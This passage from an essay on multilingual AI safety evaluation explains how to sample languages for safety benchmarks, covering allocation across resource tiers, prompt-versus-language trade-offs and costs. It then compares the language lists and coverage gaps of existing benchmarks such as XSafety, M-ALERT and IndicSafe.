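For an average over languages, Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional allocation. Equal allocation does slightly worse than drawing 20 languages from the whole frame without tiers, which would have an error of 4.3. Allocation proportional to speakers is the one to avoid, even though it looks fair, because it leaves two languages to represent 140. If a report has to give both averages, the compromise allocation comes close to the best result for each.

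The speaker column assumes that the evaluator selects languages within each tier in proportion to their number of speakers. Strictly, the spreads should then be weighted by number of speakers too.

The spreads are weak evidence, because each comes from four languages that Yong and colleagues picked by hand. Even if the four languages were a random draw from a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 16.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 9 to 61. At 9, with the other spreads unchanged, the allocation for languages would still be 2, 2 and 16, because the low tier is so large. The speaker allocation of 8, 4 and 8 would change more easily. An evaluator with no earlier results for a similar model can assume equal spreads, which makes Neyman allocation the same as proportional allocation.

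### More languages or more prompts

The evaluator also has to decide how many prompts to send in each language. Suppose the low tier gets 4,000 prompts in all. The standard error of its average is

√(S²/m + V/(mk))

where m is the number of languages, k is the number of prompts in each, and S is the spread between languages. V is the variance of a single answer, the average of p(1 − p) over the languages, where p is a language's unsafe rate. For the four low-tier languages in the 2023 test, V is about 2,080 in squared percentage points.

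| Languages | Prompts in each | From differences between languages (S²/m) | From the prompts (V/mk) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 66.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 points |
| 16 | 250 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 points |

Almost all of the error comes from not having tested the other languages. With four languages, even a million prompts in each would leave the error above 8 points.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator chose the languages at random from the tier and that their unsafe rates are independent. It therefore doesn't apply to a hand-picked list, and it is too optimistic for a list that includes several closely related languages.

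It also assumes independent prompts, which is rarely true because evaluators usually translate one set of prompts into every language. If that set happens to contain unusually easy prompts, the error affects all the languages. In the worst case, the prompt term is V/k instead of V/(mk), and the standard errors become 8.3 points for 4 languages and 5.0 for 16. Using more languages still reduces the error, but by less than it would with independent prompts.

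Cost is a better argument for fewer languages. With human translation, each language brings fixed costs for finding people and checking the judge. Burkert and colleagues hired three professional linguists for every language in M-GATE. But with machine translation, a new language costs almost nothing. Yong and colleagues reported a price of 2 cents per 1,000 characters in 2023, so translating 520 prompts of about 100 characters each would cost roughly a dollar.

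Suppose each language costs $3,000 to set up and each prompt $4 to translate and check (invented prices). Four languages with 1,000 prompts each then cost $28,000, while sixteen with 250 each cost $64,000. To compare them fairly, the evaluator should hold the money constant instead of the number of prompts. Surveyors have the same problem when they choose between visiting more areas and interviewing more households in each, and the usual solution for the number of prompts per language is

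k = √((C / c) × (V / S²))

where C is the cost of setting up a language and c the cost of a prompt. Here k is about 77. A budget of $28,000 would pay for eight languages at that rate, with enough left over to raise the number of prompts to 125 in each. The standard error is 5.9 points, compared with 8.2 for four languages at the same price.

The best number of prompts per language differs between tiers. In the high tier, it would be about 200 at the same prices, because GPT-4's rates varied so little between languages. An evaluator who plans to publish a figure for each language, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, also needs enough prompts to make each figure informative. With 125 prompts and a rate near 35 percent, each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the true rate is 1 percent, a test of 125 prompts will find no failures more than a quarter of the time.

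If low-tier languages cost more to test, the evaluator can divide each tier's NₜSₜ by the square root of its cost per language. If a low-tier language costs four times as much as a language in the other tiers, this halves the low tier's relative weight. The allocation for speakers would then change from 8, 4 and 8 to about 10, 5 and 5, but the allocation for languages would hardly change.

### A complete selection

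The 30 languages of M-GATE, divided into three tiers of ten, make a realistic sampling frame because Burkert and colleagues found three qualified linguists for each. The frame leans towards languages with official backing, since a language needed a settled written standard to be included. Kurdish, for example, was left out because it has two competing standards and two scripts. Suppose a safety team can afford to test ten of the 30, has a judge that works in all of them, and wants an average that counts languages equally.

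English is its own stratum and always has a place in the sample. That leaves nine places for the three tiers, which contain 9, 10 and 10 languages. With the spreads from 2023, NₜSₜ is about 23, 47 and 163 for these tiers, and Wright's method gives them 2, 2 and 5 places.

The team splits each tier into Latin-script languages and those with other scripts, so that script isn't confounded with tier. The lowest tier has five places, split three and two between these groups, and every other tier gets one language from each group. The team also allows at most one language from each family branch listed in M-GATE's table.

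A computer then shuffles the languages in each cell. The team starts with the lowest tier, where losing a language to the branch rule would matter most, and takes the first languages that the rule allows. The shuffled orders here are invented.

| Cell | Places | Shuffled order | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier, other scripts | 2 | Dzongkha, Tigrinya, Kyrgyz, Assamese | Dzongkha, Tigrinya |
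| Lowest tier, Latin | 3 | Kinyarwanda, Maltese, Guarani, Tagalog, Quechua, Fijian | Kinyarwanda, Guarani, Tagalog |
| Middle tier, other scripts | 1 | Tamil, Thai, Nepali, Khmer | Tamil |
| Middle tier, Latin | 1 | Finnish, Basque, Indonesian, Icelandic, Czech, Albanian | Finnish |
| Top tier, other scripts | 1 | Arabic, Korean, Japanese, Chinese | Korean |
| Top tier, Latin | 1 | Portuguese, French, Polish, German, Spanish | Portuguese |

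Maltese and Arabic lose their places because they are Semitic languages, like Tigrinya.

To compute the average over the frame, the team weights each result by the number of languages it represents. The weights are 1 for English, 5 for Portuguese, 4 for Korean, 6 for Finnish, 4 for Tamil, and 2 for each of the five languages from the lowest tier, for a total of 30. These weights are approximate because the branch rule slightly changes the chances of selection. The team can get better ones by simulating the draw many times, as with the Diversity Value method. If the spreads resemble those of 2023, the standard error is about 2 points, not counting error from the prompts. It is this low partly because the team tests half of the lowest tier.

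The list omits Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, which together have about 2 billion speakers. That omission is acceptable for a claim about languages but not for one about people. If every speaker counts equally, the top tier has 89 percent of the weight, and the ten places would be divided 6, 2 and 2 among the tiers. Selecting languages in proportion to their speakers would then guarantee places for English, Chinese and Spanish.

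Suppose the team can't find an available Dzongkha translator. Before the draw, it should have set a deadline for the search and a rule that the replacement is the next permitted language in the same cell. Here that is Kyrgyz, so the final list is English, Portuguese, Korean, Finnish, Tamil, Kinyarwanda, Guarani, Tagalog, Tigrinya and Kyrgyz. If a cell runs out of languages, the team should leave the place empty and report it, because a substitute from another tier would change the allocation across tiers.

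Replacing Dzongkha with Kyrgyz keeps the sample at ten languages, but Kyrgyz has about 5 million speakers, compared with 170,000 for Dzongkha, and about 130 times as many web pages. Languages without an available translator will often have fewer speakers and less text than their replacements, so the team should publish the substitution and calculate how much it could change the average unsafe rate. Each language from the lowest tier has a weight of 2 in 30. If the unsafe rate is 30 percent in Kyrgyz and would have been between 0 and 60 percent in Dzongkha, the substitution has changed the average by at most 2 percentage points.

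## How existing safety benchmarks chose their languages, and what they leave out

Few published safety benchmarks used a sampling plan like M-GATE's plan for its 30 languages. MultiJail, LinguaGuardBench and the *Minionese* benchmark of Ifebi and colleagues at least sort their languages by resource level. Other teams usually began with languages that many people speak, that a translation program handles well or that a colleague knows. They explained the choice in a sentence or two, which is often enough to tell what conclusions the list can support.

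### Lists based on numbers of speakers

XSafety, an early multilingual benchmark, has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Japanese and German. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) say they chose languages with many native speakers because unsafe answers in those languages would harm more people. They also required that models could already chat in each language.

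XSafety's list of languages doesn't follow from its selection criteria. It leaves out Portuguese, which has more speakers than German or Japanese and which ChatGPT could already chat in by 2023. Another team using the same criteria would probably have tested different languages.

XSafety also shows how an exclusion can distort a comparison between models. Wang and colleagues tested Vicuna in all nine languages other than English, but LLaMA-2 in only seven, because it didn't support Arabic or Bengali. Over the seven languages used for both models, the average unsafe rates were nearly equal, at 23.6 percent for LLaMA-2 and 23.2 percent for Vicuna. Vicuna's rates in Arabic and Bengali were 56.6 and 81.6 percent, which raised its nine-language average to 33.4 percent. Comparing that average with LLaMA-2's seven-language average makes LLaMA-2 look about ten points safer.

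*IndicSafe* has 500 prompts in each of 12 languages: Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe these as "all major Indic languages", with over 1.2 billion speakers, but "major" has no fixed meaning. The benchmark covers 12 of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The ten it omits include Assamese and Maithili, which each have millions of speakers, as well as Santali, an Austroasiatic language, and Manipuri, a Sino-Tibetan one. It has no languages from those two families, so it covers only two of the region's four large language families. It also omits Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka.

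The benchmark is stronger on translation. Native speakers translated every prompt, with instructions to preserve the intent rather than the literal wording, and bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 prompts per language.

### Lists based on law and regulation

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested five models in all 24 official languages of the European Union. They chose these languages because Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on the grounds of language, and Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity.

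If the safety claim is about official EU languages, this list needs no sampling. When an evaluator draws m languages at random from a universe of M, the error from untested languages contributes

(S² / m) × (1 − m / M)

to the variance of the average, where S is the spread of unsafe rates between languages. With all 24 languages tested, m equals M and this term is zero. Only the errors from prompts, translation and judging remain.

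Kanepajs and colleagues tested the complete list for about $135 in fees. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per language to each model and collected 24,000 answers in total. Machine translation helped keep the cost low, but two of 19 harmful prompts that models accepted in Latvian had become harmless in translation.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 gave more unsafe answers in languages with less text. The other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) showed no significant relationship. The list of languages is a weak test of this relationship, though, because it contains few languages with very little text. Only 2.2 million people in the EU, about half a percent of those counted, have a low-resource official language as their first mother tongue.

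Choosing only official EU languages also leaves out many others that people in the EU speak, such as Catalan, Basque, Romani, Turkish and Arabic. It leaves out Albanian too, because no member state has made it an official EU language.

Covering every official EU language is still practical with newer models. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in all 24 of these languages and six others. To add a language, they only had to translate a fixed set of prompts and word lists. They measured capability, not safety, but a safety team could build its test the same way.

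Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BabelSafe*, a benchmark for guard models, by extracting rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions and generating prompts directly in the language of each source. The benchmark has 13 "language settings" but only 12 languages, because it counts French and Canadian French separately. The other settings are Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

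This design makes the prompts fit local rules, but it can include a language only if the team has a regulatory document in it. None of the 12 comes from South Asia, Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Score differences between languages are also hard to interpret because each setting has its own prompts. If a guard scores lower in Turkish than in Dutch, the Turkish prompts may simply be harder.

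*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) collected 45,000 entries in 12 languages, "ranging from Hungarian to Malay", to cover diverse linguistic and cultural contexts. Some entries are translations, some are adaptations and some were first written in the language itself. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the natively written prompts have no counterparts in the other languages, so an evaluator can't use those prompts to compare languages directly.

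### Lists based on translation tools

M-ALERT covers only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues chose these languages because good translation systems existed for them and multilingual judges were proficient in them (*LLMs Lost in Translation*, 2024). They call this a "depth-over-breadth approach".

M-ALERT has about 15,000 prompts per language, so if 97 percent of answers are safe, the standard error of that rate is about 0.14 percentage points. With MultiJail's 315 prompts, it would be about 1 point. This precision makes it possible to detect small differences between languages, including some in an unexpected direction. Mistral Small gave safe answers to 93.5 percent of the English prompts and to between 95.7 and 96.9 percent in the other four languages. Llama 3.1 8B was also least safe in English.

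Large numbers of prompts also reveal failures in narrow categories. Llama 3 8B answered 67.7 percent of prompts about tax crime safely in Italian and 97.3 percent in Spanish. A benchmark with only a few tax prompts could easily miss this gap. But all five languages belong to one family and use one script, so the results are poor evidence about Thai or Swahili.

Friedrich and colleagues criticise the Aya red-teaming set, from the research lab Cohere For AI, for having only a few hundred examples. It covers eight languages, but Kanepajs and colleagues note that its makers reported results for only six, all of them high-resource. A language in a dataset counts as tested only if results for it have been reported.

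*SEALGuard* (2025) introduced SEALSBench, a Southeast Asian benchmark with 29,604 English prompts machine-translated into nine languages: Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. These languages were chosen because the regional model SeaLLM supported them. Javanese is missing, although it has more first-language speakers than Khmer, Lao and Burmese combined.

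*AIR-BENCH Live* gives no reason for choosing Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese alongside English. The choice also fits poorly with the regulations the benchmark draws on. Of the 31 policy clauses behind its new risk categories, six come from China's internet regulator, and one group of risks is labeled "China-unique". But the benchmark has no Chinese prompts, so it tests models on Chinese rules only in other languages.

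### Lists based on the people available

For the joint test by government institutes, Vij and colleagues wanted a mix of higher- and lower-resourced languages and needed staff who spoke them fluently. In each language, 400 of the 699 prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The institutes had to translate these prompts, and for some languages they finished only part of the set. They may have excluded those languages from the headline figures, so the average may cover fewer languages than the full list.

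A later exercise tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same reason for choosing English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Compared with the earlier list, this one adds Hindi and omits Cantonese and Malay.

Both lists reflect the skills of individual staff as much as the populations of the member countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who did what in these exercises and an earlier pilot. Canada's institute annotated the Cantonese and Farsi answers in the first test. No Indian institute supported the work in Telugu and Hindi, and the pilot reported results for Swahili and Yoruba with no documented African role in the analysis.

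In the exercise on agents, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring. Fluent annotators who can't change the judge can only record its mistakes. The researchers found no proof that this division of work caused the errors, and AI judges often do worse in languages with little text anyway.

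### The lists side by side

The next table compares the lists on the same five questions. Its last column compares the languages tested with the universe given in the first column. The table does not include *LinguaSafe*.

| List | Universe claimed | Frame | Strata fixed in advance | Choice within the frame | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | Languages in which people use deployed models | Languages in which models could already chat | None | Many native speakers | Portuguese, Indonesian, all small languages |
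| M-ALERT | Users in "diverse communities" | Languages with good translation systems and a capable judge | None | Five languages, for depth | Everything outside two branches of Indo-European |
| EU study | The EU's official languages | The same 24 | None needed | All | Nothing in the universe |
| SEALSBench | Southeast Asian languages | Nine languages that SeaLLM supports | None | All | Javanese, Cebuano |
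| *IndicSafe* | "All major Indic languages" | Languages with native-speaking translators | None | No rule given | Assamese, Maithili, Santali |
| *BabelSafe* | Diverse regulatory and cultural settings | Jurisdictions with AI rules | Jurisdiction | One setting for each jurisdiction | Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | "Non-English prompts" | Not stated | None | No reason given | Chinese, Arabic, Hindi |
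| Joint tests | Languages in which people use frontier models | Languages that staff speak fluently | Higher- and lower-resourced, without cut-offs | A spread of both | Spanish, Arabic, Bengali |

None of these teams chose their languages at random, so none of the lists supports a margin of error for languages outside it. Every study except the EU one would need that margin to make claims about the full set of languages it chose from.

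### Which languages recur and which never appear

The following count is new and covers ten language lists: the one from MultiJail and those in the table, with the two joint tests counted separately. It treats Mandarin and "Chinese" as one language, Cantonese as a separate language, and Canadian French as French.

| List | Languages | Families | Languages in non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 10 | 4 | 6 |
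| M-ALERT | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| EU study | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| SEALSBench, with English | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| *IndicSafe* | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| *BabelSafe* | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| First joint test | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Joint test of agents | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| MultiJail | 10 | 8 | 5 |

A longer list isn't necessarily more varied. The EU's 24 languages come from three families, while MultiJail's ten come from eight.

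The ten lists contain 106 entries but only 54 different languages. English is on nine of them, and *IndicSafe* uses it as the reference version. French and Chinese are on six lists each, and Japanese and Spanish are on five each. Thirty-five languages appear on only one list, 17 of them only because the EU study included every official EU language.

The 54 languages come from 12 of the world's more than 200 language families, and 30 of the languages are Indo-European. Twenty-five originated in Europe, 28 in Asia and one, Swahili, in sub-Saharan Africa. The lists cover scripts better than families, with 20 included, but nine of these come only from *IndicSafe* and SEALSBench. The Ge'ez, Hebrew, Georgian, Armenian and Tibetan scripts are absent.

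The 54 languages include no indigenous languages of the Americas or Australia, and no Papuan languages, creoles or sign languages. Papua New Guinea alone has more than 800 languages. A test of text can reasonably omit sign languages, but not the other groups.

The ten lists are not a random sample of safety research, and other studies have filled some of these gaps. The 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong, Menghini and Bach included Guarani, and later studies covered Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Haitian Creole. TukaBench added seven African languages.

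Comparing the benchmarks with Meta's translation model NLLB helps separate gaps in the frame from gaps in the choice. NLLB's 200 languages include Guarani, Ayacucho Quechua, Central Aymara, Haitian Creole, Papiamento, Kabuverdianu and Tok Pisin. A random choice of 54 languages from the 200 would miss all seven about one time in nine. That is not very unlikely, so such languages may be absent mainly because so few of them are in anyone's frame. But NLLB also has more than 40 languages from sub-Saharan Africa. A random choice of 54 would include about 11 of them, while the ten benchmarks include only one. For African languages, the choice is clearly a large part of the problem, at least for teams willing to use machine translation.

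### What the literature surveys found

Safety research as a whole is even more focused on English than these benchmarks, which were designed to be multilingual. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers published from 2020 to 2024 at major language technology conferences and workshops. It found a large and growing gap in research attention between English and other languages. Even languages with plenty of text received very little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own.

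They also found that safety papers on English often document their language poorly. Readers may then mistake results from English prompts for results about models in general. This fault takes almost no effort to fix, unlike a poor choice of languages.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. It finds that most benchmarks still rely on translation and that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. It describes at least five for Southeast Asia but only three for Africa, one of which, Uhura, mainly tests truthfulness and science knowledge.

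The shortage in Africa is unlikely to come from the search, because the search terms included "African languages", Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. The review is much weaker evidence about other regions. Its main search terms included no language of the Americas or the Pacific, so it could have missed studies there. It also covered only studies written in English.

The review by Lemofouet and colleagues is useful for finding benchmarks, but an evaluator should check the original descriptions. For instance, the review says that SEALSBench contains "locally sourced" prompts, whereas *SEALGuard* says that they were all written in English and translated with Google Translate. The review describes PolyGuardPrompts, a test of guard models in 17 languages, as a mixture of real multilingual conversations and human-checked translations. The real conversations underrepresent groups who use chatbots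 less.

### When a narrow list is the right choice

A short list of languages is acceptable if the claims based on it are limited to those languages. A company with a legal duty in 24 languages should test those before adding others, such as Quechua. A company that knows which languages its customers write in can justify testing those first, because failures in them are already reaching people.

Quality is another good reason. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers and appears in none of the ten lists. The prompts are short and resemble what an ordinary user might type. However, the benchmark covers only Standard Albanian. Zaghouani et al. warn that harmful slang often occurs in dialects, so the test may underestimate the risk.

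The need for fluent speakers limits how many languages a team can cover, so it can be tempting to do without them. The widest list among these examples comes from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data. According to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, the company tested ten models in 79 languages, using 210,000 pairs of models and prompts. That averages about 266 prompts per model in each language, enough for a rough rate. The company found large gaps between languages, but it has a commercial interest in finding them, so its results need extra scrutiny despite the long list.

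The strongest argument for keeping an old list of languages is that new results can be compared with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in MultiJail's ten languages, so a change of languages can't explain why some of these models failed most in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also used older lists, comparing its own test in 12 European languages with two existing toxicity benchmarks, one covering all 12 and the other covering eight.

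Reusing an earlier benchmark's list of languages repeats its omissions. Developers can also train on a public benchmark until a model's performance in those languages no longer represents its performance in others. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core of languages and draw a few new ones for each round. Evaluators can then use the core to measure change over time and the new languages to check whether improvements extend beyond it.

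The claims that each list can support are narrower than most of their titles suggest.

| List | What it can show |
|---|---|
| XSafety | How a model's safety differs among ten widely spoken languages |
| M-ALERT | Small differences among five western European languages, including in narrow types of harm |
| EU study | Unsafe rates for machine-translated prompts in every official EU language |
| SEALSBench | Whether a guard recognises machine-translated prompts in nine languages |
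| *IndicSafe* | How often the safety of a model's answers changes across 12 South Asian languages |
| *BabelSafe* | Whether a guard can apply local rules in 13 settings |
| *LinguaSafe* | Failures in 12 languages, with direct comparisons only where the prompts match |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | Whether adding Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese changes a model's English score |
| Joint tests | Failures that fluent readers have confirmed in the listed languages |

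### A checklist for a new benchmark

Seven questions are usually enough to judge a new list. The answers here are for the joint test of agents by Seah and colleagues.

| Question | Joint test of agents |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion name the languages it covers? | Partly. The report lists all nine, but one aim was to learn how safe agents are "across languages". |
| Could another team apply the selection rule and get the same list? | No. Many lists would give a spread of resource levels among the languages that staff speak. |
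| Did the evaluators fix the groups before choosing languages? | Partly. They wanted higher- and lower-resourced languages but gave no cut-off. |
| Are the prompts the same in every language? | Mostly. The institutes translated one set of English tasks and adapted the tools to local coding practice. |
| Did fluent speakers check the answers? | Yes, but they could see the AI judges' labels, which may have influenced their own. |
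| Did the judge work equally well in every language? | No. It was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. |
| Can readers see the results for each language? | Yes. The report analyses each of the eight translated languages separately. |

If annotators sometimes followed a judge's mistaken label, the measured disagreement between annotators and judges is too low, and the judges were less reliable than the figures suggest. Anyone repeating the exercise should hide the judges' labels until the annotators have finished. The existing results are still useful evidence about two agents in nine languages, but they can't provide a failure rate for languages in general.
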